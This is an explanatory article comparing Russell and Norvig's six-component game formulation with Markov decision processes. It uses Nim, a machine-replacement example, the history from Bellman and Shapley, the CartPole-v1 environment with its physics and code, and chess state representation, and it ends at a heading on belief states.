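# Markov Decision Processes and the Game Formulation of Control Problems

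## The six components of a game and the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses actions whose results depend partly on chance. Applied mathematicians developed it in the 1950s for questions such as when to replace an ageing machine. Today it is the standard starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The game formulation comes from a different line of work and describes a board game such as chess as a search problem, so that a program can look ahead through the possible moves. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a game with six components, and many courses and code libraries have adopted their list.

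Designers of control problems for learning agents, such as balancing a pole on a cart or moving a block with a robot arm, tend to treat the six components of a game as the parts of an MDP. Most of the components do correspond to parts of an MDP, but where they don't, the designer has to make a decision that the rules of a board game would already have settled.

### Russell and Norvig's definition

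Russell and Norvig treat a game as a search problem with an opponent in it. They call the two players MAX and MIN; MAX moves first and the players then alternate. In the third edition of the book the components are:

- **The initial state, S₀**: how the game stands before anyone has moved.
- **PLAYER(s)**: the player who has the move in state s.
- **ACTIONS(s)**: the set of legal moves in state s.
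- **RESULT(s, a)**: the transition model, which gives the state that follows when the player makes move a in state s.
- **TERMINAL-TEST(s)**: true if the game is over in state s and false otherwise. The states where it is true are the terminal states.
- **UTILITY(s, p)**: the number that player p receives when the game ends in terminal state s. In chess a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a draw ½.

The fourth edition renames PLAYER to TO-MOVE and TERMINAL-TEST to IS-TERMINAL without changing the functions. Existing code mixes the two sets of names. The Java interface in *Adversarial Search*, a notebook that accompanies the textbook, has methods called getPlayer and isTerminal. The Python class in *Nim, nim.py and games.py*, a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has to_move and terminal_test.

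Rhodes College's *Adversarial Search* lecture slides restrict the list to deterministic, turn-taking, two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information. Zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss, and perfect information means that both players see the whole state. *Games*, lecture notes for Stanford's introductory AI course CS221, accordingly leave out rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, and poker, where players hide their cards from each other.

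The list doesn't need an entry for the set of states, because the initial state, ACTIONS and RESULT are enough to generate it. The set consists of S₀ and every state reachable from it by legal moves, which is how Plaat (2020) defines a game's state space in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. Paraphrases often add the set anyway. The lecture notes *Adversarial Search* (2020) list "states" separately after the initial state, and Helmert (2026), in the University of Basel course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, defines a game as a seven-part object whose first part is a finite set of positions.

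Both conventions work, but they can yield different sets. Helmert's running example is a game in which two players take turns either adding one to a number or squaring it, and keep only the last digit. Play starts at 1 and stops at 6 or 7, or after four moves. His set contains 50 positions, one for each digit and each count of moves made so far, but only 22 of them can occur in play. Helmert estimates that chess has roughly 10⁴⁰ reachable positions, so nobody could write out its set under either convention. A designer of a control problem usually follows the explicit convention and declares every angle and speed within some range to be a state, without knowing which of them the system can reach.

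Some games also need a separate TERMINAL-TEST because they can end while a player could still move. In the UMBC lecture's Python class, a state is terminal by default if ACTIONS returns nothing. This is enough for checkmate and stalemate in chess, but not for Helmert's number game, where a player at 6 could still add one and only a separate rule stops play.

### A heap of three stones

In Nim, players take turns removing stones from heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In the usual version, a player may take any number of stones from one heap each turn. Charles Bouton published the winning method for this version in 1901. A smaller variant is enough to show all six components of a game. It has one heap of three stones, and players take one or two per turn.

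A state must include the size of the heap and whose turn it is. The state (2, MIN) has two stones in the heap and MIN to move.

| Component | Nim with three stones |
| --- | --- |
| Initial state | (3, MAX) |
| PLAYER | the second entry of the pair |
| ACTIONS | take 1 or 2 if at least two stones remain; take 1 if one remains; none if the heap is empty |
| RESULT | subtract the stones taken and pass the turn: taking 2 from (3, MAX) gives (1, MIN) |
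| TERMINAL-TEST | true when the heap is empty |
| UTILITY | −1 for the player whose turn it would be at the empty heap, +1 for the other, who took the last stone |

The minimax value of the starting position is the utility that MAX ends up with when each player always makes the best move available. The definition starts at the end of the game and works backward.

- If s is terminal, MINIMAX(s) = UTILITY(s, MAX).
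- If MAX has the move, MINIMAX(s) is the largest value of MINIMAX(RESULT(s, a)) over the legal moves a.
- If MIN has the move, it is the smallest such value.

Six states can occur in this game, and the definition fixes their values from the bottom up.

| State | Where the moves lead | Value for MAX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, MAX) | game over, MIN took the last stone | −1 |
| (0, MIN) | game over, MAX took the last stone | +1 |
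| (1, MAX) | (0, MIN), worth +1 | +1 |
| (1, MIN) | (0, MAX), worth −1 | −1 |
| (2, MIN) | (1, MAX), worth +1, or (0, MAX), worth −1 | −1 |
| (3, MAX) | (2, MIN), worth −1, or (1, MIN), worth −1 | −1 |

The starting position is a loss for the player to move. If MAX takes one stone, MIN takes two; if MAX takes two, MIN takes the last one. From any heap whose size is a multiple of three, the second player wins the same way, by bringing the total taken in each round to three. From any other heap, the player to move wins by leaving a multiple of three. The table also shows why the state includes whose turn it is, since a heap of one stone is worth +1 to MAX on MAX's turn and −1 on MIN's.

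MIN's plan here is a strategy, a rule that fixes a player's move in every state where that player has the turn. It is a winning strategy because it wins against every strategy MAX could use. In general, MAX can secure at least the minimax value however MIN plays, and gets exactly that value if MIN plays perfectly. An opponent who moves at random would sometimes take one stone from a heap of two and lose a game it could have won, but minimax does not rely on such mistakes.

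### The Markov decision process

An MDP has one decision-maker, usually called the agent, and no opponent. Plaat gives the common definition with five parts:

- **S**, a set of states, finite in the basic theory.
- **A**, a set of actions, written A(s) where the available actions depend on the state.
- **P(s′ | s, a)**, the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each s and a these probabilities sum to 1.
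- **R(s, a, s′)**, the reward, a number the agent receives on that transition.
- **γ** (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later reward shrinks per step of delay.

Authors group these components differently without changing the theory. Some combine P and R into a single function p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the reward. Others treat γ as part of the objective and count four parts.

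A process has the Markov property if, given the present state sₜ and action aₜ, the probability of any next state and reward does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* trace the idea to physics, where the position and momentum of a rigid body of known inertia, together with the torques on it, are enough to predict where it will be, regardless of how it came to be moving that way.

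A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, so that π(s) is an action, or stochastic, so that π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. An agent following a policy from time t collects a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

If no reward is larger than M in size and γ is below 1, the return can never exceed M/(1 − γ) in size, even if the process runs forever. With γ = 1 the sum may grow without limit unless something brings the process to an end. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. It satisfies an equation that ties each state to its successors:

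Vπ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ( R(s, π(s), s′) + γVπ(s′) )

In words, the value of a state is the average, over everything that could happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This form is for a deterministic policy; a stochastic one adds an average over actions. Let V∗(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces the policy's choice by the best choice:

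V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) )

An agent that knows V∗ and P can act optimally by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. This policy depends only on the present state because, under the Markov property, the history could not improve the choice. The expression after the maximum, for one particular action, is the action value Q∗(s, a), which many learning algorithms estimate directly.

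A machine that wears out makes a small example. When the machine is good, running it earns 10 per period, and by the next period it has become worn with probability ⅓. A worn machine earns 4 per period and stays worn. The owner of a worn machine may instead spend a period replacing it, which costs 3 and yields a good machine. Let γ be 0.9. The optimality equation then has the solution V∗(good) = 70 and V∗(worn) = 60:

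- Good: 10 + 0.9 × (⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × 60) = 70.
- Worn, replace: −3 + 0.9 × 70 = 60.
- Worn, keep running: 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58.

Replacing the worn machine is worth 60 and running it is worth 58, so the owner should replace it. With γ = 0.5 the values are 17 and 8, and the owner should keep running the worn machine, since replacing it is worth only −3 + 0.5 × 17 = 5.5. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem, because changing it can change the best behavior even if the machine stays the same.

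Value iteration approximates the solution. It starts with any values, say zero for both states, puts them into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and repeats with the results. The first pass gives 10 and 4, and the second gives 17.2 and 7.6. On the third pass, replacing a worn machine becomes better than running it, with a value of 12.48 compared with 10.84. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

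### The two definitions side by side

| | Six-component game | MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | one initial state | often unstated |
| Who decides | PLAYER(s) | a single agent |
| Choices | ACTIONS(s) | A(s) |
| What follows a move | one state, RESULT(s, a) | probabilities, P(s′ \| s, a) |
| End of play | TERMINAL-TEST(s) | none |
| What counts | UTILITY(s, p), at the end | R(s, a, s′), at every step |
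| Weight of later gains | no discount | γ |
| Best play | minimax | Bellman optimality equation |

The difference in transitions is the easiest to reconcile. A deterministic rule is a probability distribution that gives one outcome probability 1, so RESULT fits into P without loss. But once transitions are probabilistic, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Minimax only compares utilities, so any scale that keeps the order of outcomes leads to the same moves. This is why the Stanford CS221 notes can score a chess win as +∞ and a loss as −∞. An MDP averages utilities, and the average of +∞ and −∞ is undefined. Even with finite utilities, widening the gap between a draw and a win can change which gamble is best, so a designer who reuses a game's utilities in an MDP has to choose their sizes carefully.

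Stanford CS221 identifies the player function as the main difference between the two models. In an MDP, the outcome of an action can depend on chance, which limits the agent's control, but the model includes the probability of each outcome. It includes no such probabilities for an opponent's moves. If γ is 1, every transition is certain, and every reward is zero except on the move that ends the game, the Bellman optimality equation reduces to MAX's line of the minimax definition. MIN's line has no counterpart because an MDP has no minimizing player. Plaat writes that chess and Go "can easily be formulated as MDPs", with γ = 1 and certain transitions, but his own procedure for evaluating their positions takes a minimum wherever the second player moves, so it is a game-tree method in MDP vocabulary. His claim is strictly true only once the opponent's way of playing is fixed.

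The MDP is the more general model of payoffs, since a reward that is zero until the last step is equivalent to a utility. CS221 notes this but keeps the utility function because it reflects the all-or-nothing character of most games. In chess, for example, capturing pieces earns nothing unless the player goes on to win. This also makes games hard, because the player gets no signal until the end.

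The MDP as defined has no terminal test, so it continues indefinitely. To represent an ending, modelers usually add an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives zero reward.

Russell and Norvig treat the two models separately. In the third edition, games are covered in chapter 5, in the part on problem-solving, and MDPs in chapter 17, in the part on uncertain knowledge. The meaning of "utility" also changes between the chapters. In chapter 17, the utility of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward, which most of the reinforcement learning literature calls its value. A "six-component MDP" is therefore a hybrid that neither chapter defines. A typical one takes the initial state, the legal actions and the terminal test from the game, takes the transition probabilities, the rewards and the discount factor from the MDP, and drops PLAYER because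 there is only one agent. The result also has six components, which may be why it is so easily mistaken for the original.

### Origins

The two models were more closely related at first than modern textbooks suggest. On 3 September 1953 Bellman gave the address that became *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). He considered a system that passes through a series of states under a series of decisions, and he called any sequence of decisions a policy. He observed that one does not need the whole sequence in advance, only a rule that gives the next decision from the current state. The reason is his principle of optimality, which states that whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state. In this early version the return depended only on the final state, much as utility does in a game. Bellman also noted that a deterministic process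 is a special case of a stochastic one, and he closed his examples with a two-player game in which each side tries to ruin the other.

The following month Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, put two players into a process of this kind. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the model in modern notation. Play moves among a finite number of states. In each state both players choose simultaneously, and their choices determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next state. At every step the game also has a chance of stopping that is at least s, a positive number. If no payment is larger than M, the expected total is at most M/s, which is the bound for a discounted return with 1 − s in place of γ. Shapley proved that each state has exactly one value and that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. He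 proved this by repeating a calculation whose errors shrink by a factor of 1 − s each time. When the second player has no real choice, this calculation is value iteration, a connection that researchers recognized only later.

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, gave the one-player model its name, in a paper for the RAND Corporation dated 18 April. The paper's central equation, in slightly modernized notation, is:

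f(N, i) = max over q of ( b(i, q) + Σⱼ a(i, j, q) f(N − 1, j) )

Here f(N, i) is the best expected total over N remaining stages from state i, q is the decision, b is the immediate gain and a is the probability of moving from i to j. The gain now arrives at every stage, not only at the end. There is no discount factor, so totals keep growing with N. Bellman proved that the total grows in proportion to N, at a rate equal to the best average gain per stage, if every state has at least some fixed positive probability of coming next, whatever the current state and decision. Equipment replacement motivated the paper. Bellman described a machine with several hidden sources of failure. Its state is the number of items it has produced since each source was last examined. At each stage the operator must carry on, inspect or replace parts.

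Later work connected the two models. Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, removed Shapley's requirement that play must stop, and observed that a game in which one player is a dummy reduces to a one-player process. The usual classification today starts with stochastic games and treats the other models as special cases. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, for instance, defines turn-based games as stochastic games in which each state belongs to one player, and MDPs as turn-based games in which one player owns every state where there is a choice to make. Under this classification, a board game is a turn-based game without chance, and an MDP is a turn-based game without a second player.

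Reinforcement learning adopted the MDP late. Its older root is the psychology of animal learning, and for decades the study of trial and error had little contact with Bellman's methods, which computed answers from a complete model without learning. Chris Watkins brought the two together in 1989 by treating the learner's task as an MDP with unknown probabilities, and most of the field has since adopted that treatment. His algorithm, Q-learning, estimates Q∗ from experience without an explicit P or R. It needs only a source of samples, such as a physics simulator, that takes an action and returns a next state and a reward.

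## A worked example: balancing a pole on a cart

A hinge joins the foot of a pole to a cart on a short track. The pole can tip only left or right, and the only way to keep it upright is to push the cart. Control engineers used this system to demonstrate their methods before anyone treated it as a learning problem, because many unstable things, such as a two-legged walker or a rocket held up by its thrust, balance in a similar way. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, gave the task to a program that had to learn it from experience.

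Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, returned to the task with larger networks. His program was given no information about the physics. It received four numbers describing the cart and pole, chose a push, and got a signal of −1 when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps on average, and a one-layer neural network kept it up for about 16. By the end of training, after about 8,000 failures, a two-layer network averaged 120,000 steps per attempt.

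Today the task is a standard exercise in Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated reinforcement learning tasks, called environments. This environment is named CartPole-v1.

### The six components of CartPole-v1

The documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, and the source code together fix all six components.

| Component | CartPole-v1 |
| --- | --- |
| Initial state | cart position x, cart velocity v, pole angle θ from vertical and angular velocity ω, each a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 |
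| PLAYER | always the agent |
| ACTIONS | push left with 10 N or push right with 10 N, in every state |
| RESULT | the equations of motion, advanced by 0.02 s |
| TERMINAL-TEST | true if the cart is more than 2.4 m from the center or the pole more than 12° from vertical |
| UTILITY | none; instead, a reward of 1 for every step |

A board game starts from one fixed state, whereas CartPole-v1 picks a random starting state for each episode, with the pole within about 3° of vertical. This is the only random event in the task, so the same pushes from the same start always lead to the same states, as the same moves do in chess. A C program that Anderson wrote for his experiments uses a much wider range of starts, with the cart anywhere on the track and the pole at any permitted angle, turning at up to about 2 rad/s. From some of those starts, no policy can avoid failure. For example, a pole at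 0.2 rad that is turning outward at 2 rad/s passes the limit of 0.2094 rad (12°) in a single step, whichever way the agent pushes.

The four numbers are a complete state. Two of them are velocities, which a still picture of the cart and pole would not show. The cart's position has no effect on the motion, because the track is level and frictionless and a push works the same way anywhere along it. The state includes position only because the terminal test uses it.

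Gymnasium declares a range for each state variable. The range is ±4.8 m for position and ±24° for angle. These are twice the limits at which the episode ends, so the state in which the agent fails still lies inside the declared range. Velocities have no bounds.

Gravity also acts on the pole, but it follows a fixed rule and has no goal, so it belongs in RESULT and does not count as a second player. In ACTIONS, both pushes are always legal. The agent can't push more gently or leave the cart alone.

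The payoff departs furthest from the game formulation. The terminal test detects only failures, so a utility assigned to each ending could not separate good episodes from bad ones. CartPole-v1 instead gives a reward of 1 for each step, including the one on which the pole falls, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps the agent lasted, up to a limit of 500. An optional setting restores the older design, which gives 0 for every step and −1 on failure. This resembles a utility more closely, but it works only with a discount factor below 1, because with γ = 1 the return is −1 whether the failure comes after ten steps or ten thousand. Anderson used γ = 0.9, so that later failures were penalized less.

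### The equations of motion

Two balances determine how the cart and pole move. Write m for the mass of the pole, M for the mass of the cart and pole together, l for half the length of the pole, g for the acceleration of gravity and F for the push. The unknowns are a, the acceleration of the cart, and α, the angular acceleration of the pole. Campbell, studying an inverted pendulum of this kind, gives the two equations with a friction force on the cart. Without friction they are:

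M·a + m·l·α·cos θ − m·l·ω²·sin θ = F

m·l·a·cos θ + (4/3)·m·l²·α − m·g·l·sin θ = 0

The upper equation balances horizontal forces. The push has to accelerate the whole mass M and also move the pole's center sideways as the pole turns, which accounts for the term with α. The term with ω² comes from the pole's circular motion about the hinge. The hinge pulls the pole's center inward to keep it on its circle, and the pole pulls back on the cart.

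The lower equation balances torques about the hinge. Gravity's torque tips the pole further over. It is zero when the pole is upright and grows as the pole leans. The term with a represents the pole's inertia as the cart moves beneath it. If the cart accelerates to the right, the top of the pole lags behind and the pole turns to the left. The term with α is the pole's resistance to turning. A mass concentrated at the pole's center would contribute m·l², and the spread of mass along the pole adds a third as much, as Green explains in *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*.

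Solving the upper equation for a, putting the result into the lower one and collecting the terms with α gives the form that Gymnasium computes:

b = (F + m·l·ω²·sin θ) / M

α = (g·sin θ − b·cos θ) / ( l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ / M) )

a = b − m·l·α·cos θ / M

Here b is the acceleration the cart would have if the pole were rotating at a constant rate. The numerator of α is the effect of gravity, which tips the pole over, minus the effect of the cart's acceleration, which can bring it back. The subtracted term in the denominator makes the pole a little easier to turn, because the cart is free to recoil. This term approaches zero as the cart gets heavier.

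The source code, which jeremybk21 (2023) copied and modified, sets the cart's mass to 1.0 kg, the pole's mass to 0.1 kg, g to 9.8 m/s², and the time step to 0.02 s. The variable "length" is 0.5 m, which is half the pole's length, according to a comment beside it. Anderson's C program has the same numbers and equations.

Other published versions are less reliable. In *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, Florian (2007) found errors in several common ones, including the equations of the 1983 paper. A comment in the Gymnasium source cites his derivation. Algorithms Books' *Cart Pole*, a reference description of the task, has ω²·ℓ·sin(θ/2) in the formula for b, where ℓ is the full length of the pole. This term lacks the pole's mass, so the formula adds an acceleration to a force, and for this pole the term is about ten times too large. The mistake is hard to notice in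 practice because an agent could learn to balance under either formula. At 0.2 rad and 2 rad/s, the incorrect term adds 0.40 to a push of 10, while the correct term adds 0.04.

### One step by hand

Suppose the cart and pole are at rest, the pole leans 0.05 rad to the right, and the agent pushes right. Then F = 10 and ω = 0, with sin θ = 0.04998 and cos θ = 0.99875.

b = 10 / 1.1 = 9.091

α = (9.8 × 0.04998 − 9.091 × 0.99875) / (0.5 × (1.3333 − 0.0907)) = −8.590 / 0.6213 = −13.825 rad/s²

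a = 9.091 + 0.05 × 13.825 × 0.99875 / 1.1 = 9.719 m/s²

There is more than one way to compute the state 0.02 s later from these instantaneous accelerations. Gymnasium uses the explicit Euler method, which multiplies each rate of change at the start of the step by the length of the step. The cart's velocity becomes 0.02 × 9.719 = 0.1944 m/s and the pole's angular velocity becomes 0.02 × (−13.825) = −0.2765 rad/s. The cart stays at 0 and the pole at 0.05 rad because both velocities were zero at the start of the step.

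The Gymnasium source also contains a semi-implicit Euler method, which updates the velocities first and then moves the cart and pole at the new velocities. A setting in the code selects between the two.

| After 0.02 s | x (m) | v (m/s) | θ (rad) | ω (rad/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler (the default) | 0 | 0.1944 | 0.0500 | −0.2765 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.0039 | 0.1944 | 0.0445 | −0.2765 |
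| Exact solution | 0.0019 | 0.1944 | 0.0472 | −0.2768 |

The exact position and angle lie almost midway between the two approximations. Under the default method, the cart reaches 0.0039 m and the pole 0.0445 rad one step later, whichever way the agent pushes next. A push therefore never affects the position or angle of the next state, and the terminal test depends only on those two values. If the cart's current velocity will carry it past 2.4 m within the step, the agent loses with either push.

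The small errors also add up. If a pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.005 rad and falls without any push, which the task does not allow, the exact equations give a lean of about 0.133 rad after one second. Fifty steps of the default explicit method give 0.114 rad, and fifty semi-implicit steps give 0.138 rad. By default, then, the simulated pole falls noticeably more slowly than a real one with the same dimensions.

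In chess, the rules fully define the RESULT function, so it doesn't approximate anything else. In CartPole-v1, the transition function depends on the laws of physics and also on the numerical integration method and time step the designer chooses. An agent trained in this environment learns to balance the simulated pole that results from those choices.

### The same task as code

The two main functions in Gymnasium's usual interface are reset and step. Reset starts an episode and returns the first observation. Step takes an action, advances the simulation and returns the new observation, the reward and two flags. One flag shows whether the terminal test ended the episode, and the other shows whether the time limit did.

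```python
env = gymnasium.make("CartPole-v1")
obs, info = env.reset(seed=0)
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(1)  # push right
```

The environment stores the state internally, and step can only move it forward. This rules out a minimax search, which has to return to the same position to try another move. Anderson noted in 1987 that the program could not test different actions on the current state, backtrack, or take unlimited time to choose an action.

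A newer part of the library splits the task into five functions that take the state as an argument. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (*Gymnasium*, 2024) introduced it because it is closer to the mathematical definition of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only through observations. In this style, all of CartPole-v1 except its time limit takes about twenty lines. The version here omits a few arguments the task does not need.

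```python
import math

G, CART, POLE, HALF, PUSH, DT = 9.8, 1.0, 0.1, 0.5, 10.0, 0.02
TOTAL = CART + POLE

def initial(rng):
    return tuple(rng.uniform(-0.05, 0.05) for _ in range(4))

def transition(state, action):
    x, v, angle, spin = state
    push = PUSH if action == 1 else -PUSH
    s, c = math.sin(angle), math.cos(angle)
    b = (push + POLE * HALF * spin**2 * s) / TOTAL
    alpha = (G * s - b * c) / (HALF * (4/3 - POLE * c**2 / TOTAL))
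    a = b - POLE * HALF * alpha * c / TOTAL
    return (x + DT*v, v + DT*a, angle + DT*spin, spin + DT*alpha)

def observation(state):
    return state

def reward(state, action, next_state):
    return 1.0

def terminal(state):
    x, _, angle, _ = state
    return abs(x) > 2.4 or abs(angle) > math.radians(12)
```

Because `transition` takes any state, a program can compare both moves from the same position. From the state in the hand calculation, a push to the right gives the pole an angular velocity of −0.2765 rad/s, which turns it back toward vertical. A push to the left gives +0.3080 rad/s, which makes it fall faster. The agent has to drive the cart in the direction the pole is leaning.

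The functions correspond to the two formalisms as follows.

| In the code | Six-component game | MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| initial | initial state, here drawn at random | often unstated |
| transition | RESULT | P |
| observation | none, since players see the state | none; the POMDP adds it |
| reward | takes the place of UTILITY | R |
| terminal | TERMINAL-TEST | none; an absorbing state does the same work |
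| action space | ACTIONS, the same in every state | A |
| absent | PLAYER | absent |
| absent | absent | γ |

Towers and colleagues note that the `terminal` function has no counterpart in the usual definition of a POMDP and that they included it for practical reasons, though it does have a counterpart in Russell and Norvig's list. The interface has no place for the discount factor, which the person who trains the agent supplies. In *Functional Env*, the Farama Foundation describes the five-function interface as mainly for internal use and likely to change.

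In CartPole-v1, the observation is the same as the state, but it need not be. Anderson made the learning problem harder without changing the pole by rescaling the state's four numbers and shifting them so that an upright pole no longer corresponded to zero. With the original numbers, a network that had learned to push right for a pole leaning right would automatically push left for one leaning left, and he wanted a test in which the network had to learn this.

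### The designer's choices

In CartPole-v1, the two balance equations follow from mechanics, but nearly everything else is a design choice, and other designers have chosen differently for the same cart and pole.

- **Actions.** Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, a teaching demonstration, adds the option of not pushing. Gym's *Inverted Pendulum* runs the task on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics, and accepts any action between −3 and 3. The modified source by jeremybk21 accepts a push of any size.
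- **Physics.** CartPole-v1 has a rigid pole, no friction, a push that stays constant for 0.02 s, and the explicit Euler method.
- **Endings.** The same modified source raises the angle limit from 12° to 720°, so the pole can swing all the way round without ending the episode. mujocolab's *Cartpole*, a tutorial for building robot environments, has no failure states at all and stops only when time runs out.
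- **Payoff.** The mujocolab tutorial multiplies four factors between 0 and 1, one of which rewards low velocity. The product is high only when all four are, so the agent can't make up for one by improving another.
- **Starting states.** CartPole-v1 starts close to upright, and Anderson's C program starts almost anywhere.

Each combination is a different MDP, and scores on one are not comparable with scores on another. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) therefore promised in *OpenAI Gym*, the paper on Gymnasium's predecessor, to issue a new version number whenever an environment changed, and they used this task as their example. Such a change is easy to make by accident. In jeremybk21's file, the class that simulates one cart advances 0.02 s per step, while the class that simulates many carts at once advances 0.002 s. The same push lasts a tenth as long in the second class, although both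 are supposed to simulate the same cart and pole.

The task still suits the formulation unusually well. Only one agent acts, so there is no opponent to model or hold fixed. The agent needs no memory because the four observed numbers are the whole state. Apart from the hinge, nothing in the simulation touches anything else. Towers and colleagues point out that the library's classic control tasks, including this one, ignore collisions and contact forces. One set of smooth equations therefore covers every state, and a small change in the state makes only a small change in what happens next.

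The limits in the terminal test make the task easier too. In the formula for α, gravity contributes 9.8 × sin 12° = 2.0 at the edge of the permitted range, while the push contributes about 9.1 × cos 12° = 8.9. The agent can therefore accelerate the pole back toward vertical throughout the episode, though it may run out of time or track. Failure also comes quickly, since twelve random pushes last about a quarter of a second, so the steps that caused a fall are among the last few.

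## States: what must be included for the Markov property to hold

A chess diagram shows where every piece stands, but it is not a state, because two games can reach the same diagram and have different legal moves. ACTIONS therefore has no definite value for a diagram. If White's king has moved and come back, White can no longer castle. If Black has just advanced a pawn two squares, a white pawn beside it may, on the next move only, capture it *en passant*, as though it had advanced one square. The diagram doesn't show whether either of these has happened, or whose turn it is.

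*Article 9* of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) rules covers draws. It treats two positions as the same only if the same player has the move, the same kinds of pieces occupy the same squares, and every piece has the same possible moves. The last condition accounts for castling and en passant. A player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The game ends automatically at the fifth occurrence or after 75 such moves by each side. TERMINAL-TEST therefore needs the current position, a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and a list of the positions since then. Older positions cannot recur, because captured pieces never return and pawns never move backward.

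Two situations can generally count as one state only if exactly the same things can follow from both. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, traces this requirement to Kalmár's work on abstract games in the late 1920s. Ewerhart applied it to chess in 2002 by defining an enlarged position that also records the information needed to apply the repetition and fifty-move rules.

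Seven then proves that the repetition rules never change who wins under perfect play. Let P be the position and h the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move. A player who can force a win from (P, h) can also force one from P with a smaller count, because the move limit is then further away. So every winning position has a largest count, H(P), at which it is still winning. Suppose the player always chooses a move that wins at count H(P). If a move from P to Q is neither a capture nor a pawn move, it adds one to the count and Q is still winning at the new count, so H(Q) is larger than H(P). A sequence of moves that returns to P cannot include a capture or a pawn move, so H would have to rise at every move and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The winner therefore never needs to repeat a position.

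The state can thus leave out repetitions, though not the fifty-move count, if the goal is only to find the value of chess, but it must include both when building a player that makes mistakes. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The input included the current position and the fifty-move count, but no earlier positions, so such a network can rate a move as winning when it would repeat the position for the third time. To prevent this, their program checks whether the next move would trigger the repetition rule and, if so, sets its value to 50%. The program still can't plan ahead to avoid an opponent who forces repetitions. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in another chess program, SOLIS, and includes a game in which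 SOLIS reached a winning position against the engine Stockfish and then allowed a draw by repetition.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero's network the castling rights, the number of times the present position had occurred, and the number of moves without progress. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), these inputs capture the state fully, and adding a few earlier positions improves play only marginally. The first claim is nearly right, but the repetition count covers only the present position. If a position one move away has already occurred twice, moving into it allows a draw, and the count for the present position isn't enough to determine this.

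The gap matters more for a program that has to learn the rules' effects itself. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built such a program, MuZero, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and extended its chess input from the last 8 boards to the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. If the game ends after 50 moves by each side without progress, as it did for AlphaZero, no repetition can reach further back than that.

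### Two poles at the same angle

Like a chess diagram, a snapshot of a physical system can leave out part of the state. Suppose the agent in CartPole-v1 observes the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not their velocities. Two carts are in the same position and both poles lean 0.05 rad to the right, but one pole is turning right at 0.5 rad/s and the other left at 0.5 rad/s. The observations are identical, but 0.02 s later the poles lean 0.06 and 0.04 rad. If nobody pushed the carts, the first pole would fall to the right, and the second would swing up through the vertical and fall to the left. To keep the pole up, the agent should push right in the first case and left in the second, but a policy that depends only on the current observation has to treat both cases alike.

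States that produce the same observation are aliased. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named the problem perceptual aliasing and showed that it destabilizes reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and should back up if a battery charger is behind it. Its camera image is the same whether or not the charger is there.

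Aliasing can do harm even when the same action is best in all the aliased states. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) uses a problem in which the observation "Dark" covers two states, one with a treasure and one with a tiger. If the treasure gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the tiger gives 0, and γ is 0.9, the true values are 10 and 0. A learner that stores one value per observation and visits the two states equally often converges to 1/(2(1 − γ)) = 5 for "Dark", which is wrong for both states. The error spreads to earlier steps, where the observations "Left" and "Right" each get a value of γ/(2(1 − γ)) = 4.5. The latest observation is still enough to act optimally in this problem, just as perfect play in chess doesn't require the repetition count. But many learning algorithms use these values to improve their policy, so wrong values can still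 make the policy worse.

### Belief states

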